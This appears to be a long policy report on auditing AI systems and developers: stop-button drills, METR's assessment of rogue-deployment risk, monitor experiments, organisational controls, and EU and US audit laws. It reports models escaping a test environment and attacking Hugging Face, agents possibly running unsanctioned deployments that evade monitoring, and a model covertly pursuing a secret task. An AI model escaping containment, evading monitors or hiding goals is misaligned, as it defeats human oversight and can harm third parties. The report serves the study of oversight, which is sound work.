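Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, though people often use the words interchangeably. Control means acting on a system before or while it runs, to prevent a failure. Oversight means supervising it through policy or management, or reviewing afterwards what it did, so that someone can repair the harm or prevent the next failure. A nurse who moves a patient up the queue exercises control, while a manager who reads the monthly list of overrides exercises oversight and cannot help a patient who waited too long three weeks ago. Oversight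 can prevent harm only when it leads to control, as when an alarm prompts someone to step in.

Companies often cite a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the system's actions, as evidence of control. Manheim and Homewood argue that in some automated processes this approval is only a formality, because nobody designed the process to respect the person's judgement. A person can also be too slow to supervise a system. No driver could supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, for example, so engineers set its limits in advance. An auditor should therefore compare how soon harm could occur with how long a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. If the harm would come first, the developer needs automatic limits, and in some cases may have no adequate way to supervise the system.

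A control that once worked can also fail when circumstances change. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger could take over in heavy rain. The plan fails once the operator uses the car to transport children. They recommend that developers write down, for each method of supervision, the risk it addresses, the conditions it needs and the ways it can fail. An auditor could then check each condition.

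Auditors need to test a stop button with a drill. One Saturday night, without warning, the hospital's auditor asks the nurse in charge to switch off the ranking in a full-scale simulation. The button works within two seconds, but the list of waiting patients also disappears, and the staff need 25 minutes to rebuild the queue by hand. The hospital would have passed a checklist review, but the system did not meet Article 14's requirement to halt in a safe state. AESIA's guide calls for both immediate deactivation and a plan for keeping the service running. The auditor has to watch the whole drill, including how long it takes to find someone with the authority to press the button. The company usually supplies only the written procedure and the records of its own past drills.

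A shutdown control also helps only if someone knows when to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter to the company, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". OpenAI later told lawmakers that its engineers were developing automated shutdown capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Automation could shorten the delay between detecting a problem and shutting the system down, but the problem must still be detected first.

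Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that same month. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. No such requirement existed at the time, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). If the bill became law, someone would still have to check that these controls worked and that the right people would know when to use them.

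### Can a developer control its own agents?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 after a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the broadest outside attempt to answer this question. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was improving.

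METR ran its own evaluations on these models and on public ones. It combined the results with information from the companies, published literature and a separate red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. It then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

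METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that, in February and March 2026, the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. This second finding is only moderately reassuring, because it depends partly on the agents' limits at the time, which METR expected to shrink substantially within months.

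The pilot covered companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically rather than with each release. This suits the risk because a test tied to one model's launch could easily miss that the model was used internally beforehand, or that one monitoring team has to watch several models at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had already set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole and combine the results into a picture of the industry.

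METR could observe the models' behaviour directly, but it relied heavily on the companies for information about how they used and monitored their agents. Any company could have silently left the pilot before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR noted this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these terms helps readers weigh them, but the absence of a particular criticism does not show that METR found no fault.

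Some reviews involve no direct observation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's account of the risk that its models will act against their developer's intentions, and is based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in the company's argument but cannot establish that the safeguards work as described.

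A closer equivalent of the nurses' test would measure whether a developer's monitoring catches a harmless planted case. METR has done early work on this with automated monitors, which are AI systems that watch other AI systems. In one experiment, a model worked on an ordinary software task while secretly attempting another, and the researchers measured how well a monitor could detect the secret task. The monitor did much better when it could read the model's reasoning. This experiment measured detection in a laboratory, so to test control, an auditor would also need to check that the alert reaches a person at the company and time how long that person takes to stop the agent.

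In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that the field is ready to audit the risk that AI systems might try to undermine human control. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She finds the companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove, and would rather see outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence.

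Her objection is strong against any auditor who claims to certify that a developer's agents are under control, but weaker against a narrow claim. For example, a developer could claim that the person on duty can halt every internal agent within ten minutes of an alert, at any hour. An auditor could test that by choosing the hour, triggering a harmless alert and watching what happens.

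## What do auditors check in the organisations behind the system?

A drill in which the person on duty halts a developer's agents one night doesn't show that anyone will be on duty next month, or that a manager will leave the alerts on during a busy launch. Both depend on the organisation, and so does much of the harm a model can do. A model may refuse every request for help with a weapon, but anyone who steals its weights can run it without the developer's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft, and they think there are probably many more cases. A developer may also test a model well but release it despite bad results because an executive wants to keep up with a competitor.

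In an institutional check, auditors examine the rules, people and decisions around a system. This also helps them judge the technical evidence, since a test report deserves less trust if its writers would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of frontier AI still focused mostly on models and seldom covered safety culture or how companies manage risk.

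### Seven checks and the evidence for them

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence about an organisation into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, concerns how it puts its policies into practice. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work, and technical evidence comes from system logs, test results and the model itself. Companies share structural documents most readily because these are generally the least sensitive, but auditors also learn the least from them.

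| Check | Evidence that a rule exists | Evidence that people follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | List of required tests and approvers | Dated approvals for past releases; a case where a bad result delayed a launch |
| Board oversight | The responsible committee's remit | Unredacted minutes with questions and objections; interviews with directors |
| Internal audit | Charter, reporting line to the board, yearly plan | Past findings, and proof that somebody fixed the faults |
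| Incident response | Plan with named roles and deadlines | Records of incidents and near misses; a drill |
| Information security | Rules on who may reach the model's weights | Access logs; attempted break-ins by hired testers |
| Whistleblower channels | Policy against retaliation; a choice of recipients | Case files; the later careers of people who reported; private interviews |
| Compliance with the company's safety framework | Current and earlier versions of the framework | A sample of its promises, each traced to a record |

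Board oversight is hard to judge from minutes alone, because directors can question only what managers show them. Stan reports that six frontier companies aim to convene independent board committees by 31 January 2027 under their accord with the White House, and the same limit will apply to those committees.

### A rule on paper and a rule in use

Auditors check whether a control would work if everybody followed it (design effectiveness) and whether people do follow it (operating effectiveness). A company can pass on design and fail badly on operation. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company. It had a risk register and written policies for handling incidents, but in 2017 attackers got in through known weaknesses that nobody had patched. At Boeing, audits of the 737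 MAX programme found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

It makes sense for auditors to test the design of an organisation's controls first, because testing how those controls operate takes longer and requires real events. For example, if the person who approves a release can also waive the tests, the auditor can find that serious fault without looking at past cases.

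Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, sets out a series of decisions that an auditor could trace, because each step should leave a dated record. Internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

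A hypothetical developer might have a simpler rule. Before any public release, the safety team must test the final version of the model, an internal reviewer must put any objections in writing, and the head of security must confirm that the weights are safe from theft. The chief executive must read all three documents before approving the release. To choose a release to trace, the auditor uses server records of every model that went live in the past year, because a list of approved releases would leave out any model that had skipped approval.

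The chosen model was released to the public on Thursday 12 March. The test report is dated 6 March, the security confirmation 10 March and the chief executive's approval 11 March. But the reviewer's written objections are dated 13 March, the day after the release. In an interview, she says she raised two objections by phone on 10 March and wrote them up later. The chief executive remembers the call but only one of the objections. The auditor also compares the digital fingerprint of the model the safety team tested with that of the released model. They differ because engineers trained the model further on 9 March and logged this as a minor change.

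This rule was well designed but was not followed in practice. Nobody tested the final version, and nobody can show that the chief executive knew about the second objection. An auditor using only a checklist would have missed this, because all four documents were in the file. The auditor cannot tell from one release how common such lapses are, so they trace the year's other seven releases too. They also ask for a case in which the rule stopped or changed a launch. If there is none, either every model was safe or the rule is a formality, and the auditor has to find out which. Gomez and colleagues recommend looking for a stopped launch and comparing fingerprints.

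Work of this depth belongs to the second of the four assurance levels, AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor at this level to be able to confirm that a company followed its release gate for a particular deployment.

### Internal audit

Companies can do some of this tracing themselves. An internal audit team checks a company's own controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues propose a version for frontier developers in which a chief audit executive ranks the company's risks and works out how each could lead to harm. If the risk is that a criminal uses the model for a major cyberattack, the team could audit whether the company would discover the model's hacking ability in tests, block the request with a filter, notice the misuse through monitoring and then contain it.

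The board approves a yearly plan. In the paper's example, the plan gives 100 days to the hacking tests, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response. The chief audit executive revises the plan during the year as models change, and can order a quick review of six to eight weeks after an unexpected problem. A typical finding might be that the company deletes conversations linked to an incident before investigators can study them. The team would give a named manager a deadline to fix this and later check that it was fixed.

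Internal auditors can watch a company all year and examine its most sensitive material on site, which is more access than most outsiders get. But the company pays the internal auditors' salaries, and its board decides who reads their reports. Even if the board has good reason to trust them, the public usually doesn't, because it sees neither the evidence nor the findings. Few people have the right skills, and some of them will come from the company's safety teams. They would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they helped to build.

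Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent internal chief who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The specialists add expertise and some credibility, but they still work for the company. An outside auditor can use the internal team's files to decide where to look, and should repeat a sample of the team's tests before relying on them.

### Reviews against the company's own framework

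By May 2025, 12 companies had published a safety framework, which typically sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Homewood and colleagues propose regular "compliance reviews", in which outsiders check whether each company keeps these promises. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the promises, and the way the company carries them out, would keep the risk low enough.

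A company can comply with its framework and still make a poorly supported decision. For example, METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* reports that the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated AI research covered only 16 people. A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that the right people approved the conclusion without asking whether 16 opinions were enough.

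Many promises are also too vague to break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. They suggest turning such language into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. If a company promises to keep its safety argument accurate after a release, the reviewer could check whether two named people monitor the argument and whether staff meet to discuss it after each launch. The company, or a firm it hires, would normally write the list of controls before the review, so the company could set itself an easy test. An outside reviewer should therefore be free to add controls.

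No single type of firm has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but little knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know the models but had not done compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues published their proposal to combine the two types of firm.

They are less demanding about what should follow from a bad result. In their most comprehensive option, the company would delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complied in key areas. The company itself could define the actions and the areas. In their minimalist option, an accounting firm would read only high-level documents, and the company would announce that a review had taken place but would not have to delay any release. They think this would be adequate for a first attempt. But it would give the public very little assurance, and the company could still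 advertise the review.

Anthropic promises in its policy to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedural commitments, but not how well its decisions turned out. Anthropic's check of its own compliance suggests what such a review might find. In an October 2024 entry on its website, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could have made the models look less capable than they were. Anthropic considered that risk low. A reviewer who only counted breaches would give both lapses the same weight. Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

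A developer may have good reason to change its safety framework, but doing so changes what counts as compliance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now promises delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. If it went ahead without adequate safeguards in other circumstances, a reviewer who used only the current text might find no breach. Every compliance review should therefore list what has changed in the framework since the previous review. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing earlier versions of its policy.

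### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that the company cannot rewrite. The standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. A certified organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. The certifier reads the organisation's documents and then examines a sample of its practice, so the certificate reflects some testing of how the management system operates as well as how it is designed. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

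The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not the safety of any model. The organisation chooses which of its activities to include, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may omit listed controls if it can justify the omission. A developer could hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model through a well-documented process. A new release does not require a new certificate.

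Outsiders may also learn little about how a company earned its certificate. Homewood and colleagues point out that technology companies often advertise their security certificates but show the audit reports only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor of a hospital's triage software held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the hospital could expect orderly records but would still not know how often the software misses a patient who needs immediate care.

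### The institution that uses the system

The hospital makes its own release decision when it switches the software on. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most types of high-risk system. Certain lenders and insurers must do so too. The Act classes emergency triage software as high-risk, so the hospital will need an assessment once these rules apply. It must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system could affect, what harm they might suffer and how staff will oversee the system. It must also plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain, and notify the supervising authority of the results.

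Article 27 does not require an outsider to check the assessment. In similar cases, the hospital may rely on an earlier one, including the vendor's. But the vendor does not know who works the night shift or which languages the patients speak, so the auditor concentrates on such local details.

The hospital has listed patients over 80 as a group at risk, because the software missed several of them in the first round of tests. It has not listed patients who speak little of the local language. Nurses tell the auditor they write shorter notes about these patients, which could lead the software to rank them too low. The hospital also plans to return to ranking by hand "at once" if the software fails, although that took 25 minutes in the Saturday night drill. The auditor sends a test complaint, which sits for nine days in the inbox of an employee who has left. The hospital had filled in every part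 of the assessment, but it now has to test the software on the missing group, fix the plan and find somebody to read complaints before the software goes live.

### Do these checks reward paperwork?

Sceptics can object that institutional checks favour companies that are good at producing documents. A careless company with a large compliance department may do better than a careful one that writes little down, and engineers may spend time filling in forms instead of improving safeguards. Homewood and colleagues concede that a review of vague commitments can become a box-ticking exercise. They also warn that staff may behave differently around the time of a review, or move awkward discussions to channels that leave no record.

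The objection is convincing against audits that examine only design, but weaker when the auditor chooses the evidence and tests what people do. The invented developer failed despite having all four of its documents, as did the hospital despite its completed assessment. Dated records are also useful because they make it harder for an executive to deny having known about a risk. Interviews can reveal problems that nobody has written down. During METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

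Interviews depend on staff being willing to talk. Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the board gets an update every quarter. The company also promises to protect employees from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An auditor can read the contracts and check that past reports reached the board, but may not be able to tell whether a year without reports means that nothing went wrong or that people were afraid to report.

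Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why staff stay silent, including fear of retaliation, doubt that anything will change and a financial interest in the launch. Staff at OpenAI may have become more cautious since October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers for reasons the researchers dispute. Auditors can make it easier for staff to speak by choosing whom to interview, seeing people without their managers and including some who have recently left. Former employees have less to fear from the company, although many will still own its shares.

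## Which laws and agreements require an outside audit, and how do they define independence?

An auditor can interview a developer's staff and trace its past releases only if the developer allows it. Frontier developers have mostly done so by choice, but governments are starting to require it. The EU's AI Act requires an outside body's approval before some high-risk systems can be sold, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. Other measures are much weaker. California is writing rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one, and six companies have made promises to the White House. Where these laws and agreements call for a private auditor, the company being audited nearly always chooses and pays the auditor.

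### When the EU requires a notified body

Under the AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system in the EU or puts it into service. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. In most cases, the provider does the assessment itself.

Under Article 43 of the Act, the assessment procedure depends on the system's purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams reviews its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the system complies. No outsider has to review the system first. New York City, by contrast, requires an outside bias audit before employers use some hiring software.

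Some providers need approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need this approval unless they have fully applied European technical standards that cover the Act's requirements. AI built into products that already need outside approval, such as lifts and many medical devices, goes through that product's approval procedure.

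The AI Act classes the hospital's triage software as high-risk but lets the vendor assess it. However, EU law usually treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device, and a notified body must assess most such software. An outsider will therefore probably examine the triage software, but because of medical device law rather than because the AI Act treats triage as especially dangerous.

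Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that do. They may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. These rules address the self-review and advocacy threats that accountants worry about.

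The rules do less to prevent financial dependence, since the provider normally picks the notified body and pays it. But the provider may not apply to two bodies at once, and each body must tell the others when it refuses a certificate, which makes it harder to shop around for a favorable assessment. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose its assessor.

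A provider cannot lawfully sell a system that needs a certificate without one. The notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and notified bodies can be fined too. The public can usually look up the certificate in an EU database, but not the assessment behind it.

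These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

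Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model as part of the risk assessment before release. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few auditors, and it gives developers little reason to help increase their number.

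The code calls for evaluators who do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and whose conclusions it does not control. The developer still chooses the evaluators. It is unclear when ordinary fees become financial dependence, which is a practical problem for a small non-profit evaluator with three or four clients.

Developers send their results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the public may see only a summary. The Commission can demand changes or impose fines under the Act, but a poor external evaluation does not automatically stop a release. A developer that has not signed can try to show compliance another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

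### Impartiality rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for companies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Most of its impartiality rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems. If it has done a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client's system, and a person who advised the client must wait at least two years before joining the audit. The certifier must also keep looking for other sources of bias, including shared ownership and commissions for referring clients. Under the general standard, the client's fee is a potential threat to impartiality, but the client may still pay the certifier.

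An accreditation body, usually a national one, also examines the work of accredited certifiers and can withdraw their accreditation. Evaluators of frontier models generally have no such oversight.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit requirement a significant step beyond those duties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

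The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through certain causes such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

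Every year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on these frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework, which the developer writes itself, would keep the risk low enough.

The Act's definition of independence bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. These rules would exclude an audit firm that owns shares in the developer or in which the developer has invested, but not one that earns half its income from the developer or hopes to win next year's contract.

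The Act handles individual auditors' conflicts of interest by requiring the report to list everyone involved, their conflicts and how the firm managed them. It doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing a framework it helped to write, but it requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and a court might interpret that as a ban. The Act doesn't limit how many years a firm can audit the same client, set a penalty for careless auditors or create a body to license them.

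The access rules are better. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder to check the auditor's work afterwards.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, which must be necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify them where it can. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General are also entitled only to a redacted copy. However, the Act exempts any unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected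 officials to obtain some.

A developer that fails to have the audit done, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered, a first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### The federal draft would license auditors

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by two members of the House of Representatives dated 2 June, would create a more demanding scheme. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as Illinois but would require audits every six months. Auditors would have to assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed its own rules.

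The draft treats risk mitigation as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an unusual judgement to ask of an audit firm, because two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether faster drug discovery justifies a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

Under the draft, developers would choose their own auditor, but only from "independent verification organisations" licensed by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. To get a license, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, not only of the company it audits. It would also have to report its funding sources and check its leaders and staff for conflicts of interest. The draft leaves the details to later regulations, including the hardest question, which is how an organisation can be independent of an industry that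 pays its fees.

Auditors would get access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would have to describe any material limits on that access in their reports. The reports would go to the federal center and would be exempt from public records requests. The public would get only periodic summaries of findings across companies. Compared with Illinois's approach, the government would get much more information and the public much less.

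An auditor who found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held would have seven days to tell the center. The developer would then have seven days to submit a response that included the auditor's signed opinion on whether its planned fixes were adequate. If a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer it to the US Attorney General within seven days. Penalties for refusing access or failing to hire an auditor could reach $1 million a day.

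The draft works against this by requiring the center to revoke an auditor's licence on certain findings, including that models the auditor verified have failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Read literally, this provision could require the center to revoke the licence of an auditor that honestly reported its own mistake. That would worsen what accountants call the self-review threat. The draft also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This could persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to resist a client.

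The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but it would not affect state rules about activities after deployment. The Illinois audit covers some activities of each kind, so lawyers could dispute how much of it would remain enforceable. The audit scheme and the limits on state law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

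### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. Under this law, nobody has to hire one or undergo an audit to develop or deploy an AI system.

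When writing its criteria, the agency must consider whether an auditor is operationally and managerially independent of the company it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of that company's control. The auditor may accept "reasonable market rates" but no payment that depends on the result. Each year, the auditor must also tell the agency and the legislature about relevant changes in its funding. Unlike the EU's code, the Californian text does not explicitly mention financial dependence, but it requires auditors to keep financial relationships from affecting their judgement.

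According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an earlier version of the law a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case.

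The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a firm that only tests what a model can do may not have to register.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This is the broadest definition in the American laws, and it resembles the accountants' test of how a relationship would look to an informed observer. Auditors also may not seek or accept employment with the client during the audit. The legislature dropped a stricter version that would have barred an auditor from working for the client for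 12 months afterwards. An auditor that has just given a client a favourable report can therefore begin job talks with it immediately, unless the general rule about relationships forbids it.

The auditor delivers its report to the client. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register or refer it to the Attorney General. Accountants who answer to the state's accountancy board are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions.

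Virginia does not yet require AI audits or define independence for auditors. Its law, HB 797, directs a legislative commission to study and recommend how the state could license AI auditors, and lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation and advised lawmakers in Illinois and California, so it is partly judging its own work when it calls the three states' laws a foundation.

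Licensing can remove unsuitable auditors, but it cannot make up for missing audit methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

### Government testing before release

The executive order *EO 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, creates a framework for the federal government to review the national security risks of the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. Developers take part voluntarily, O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026). An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

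This testing happens early enough to influence a release, but it is not an audit of the developer. The White House also said it was not overseeing all new models. The developer does not choose the tester, so the main worry about independence is political. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the order gives the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which models to examine. He feared that officials could use it against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic.

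Outsiders have had trouble judging whether that fear is justified. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework behind the order.

### The White House accord

The six companies that have promised to hire external auditors signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and describes it as formalising industry self-regulation.

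The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. Companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

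Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both meet the commitment even if one hired a firm that helped design its controls and agreed on a narrow scope, while the other gave full access to an auditor with no ties to it.

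Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar complaint, and its author also sells audits. It argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both critics would gain from rules that favour established firms. This does not weaken their complaint about the missing definition, but it is a reason to be wary of their remedies, especially any suggestion that accreditation proves someone can assess a frontier model.

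### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status | Who is covered | Before release? | Who chooses and pays | How it defines independence | What the public sees | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified bodies; from Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 | Some biometric systems; AI in products needing outside approval | Yes | Provider, with exceptions for public authorities | No interest in the system, design role or conflicting consultancy | Certificate details, usually | No lawful sale; fines |
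| EU Code of Practice; voluntary | Signatories with the most powerful models | Yes, with exceptions | Developer | No financial, operational or management dependence | A summary at most | Commission may act under the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42006; voluntary | Certifiers of AI management systems | No | Certified company | No consultancy; two-year gaps after some work | The certificate | Certificate refused or withdrawn |
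| Illinois SB 315; audits from Jan 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500m | No, yearly | Developer | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | Summary and redacted report | Penalties of up to $1m, then $3m, for violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; due by 2028 and 2029 | Auditors | No audit required | Company, if it wants an audit | No control by the client; no relationship likely to impair judgement | Register of auditors | Auditor loses its status |
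| Virginia HB 797; study | Nobody yet | No audit required | Not settled | Not defined | Not settled | None |
| Executive order of June 2026; voluntary | Developers of advanced models who take part | Yes, up to 30 days | Government does the testing | Not defined | Framework unpublished in early September 2026 | No duty to delay release |
| Draft Great American AI Act; not law | Frontier developers with revenue over $500m | No, every six months | Developer, from licensed auditors | Independent of the AI industry; details left to regulations | Combined findings | Response within days; possible referral; penalties for violations |
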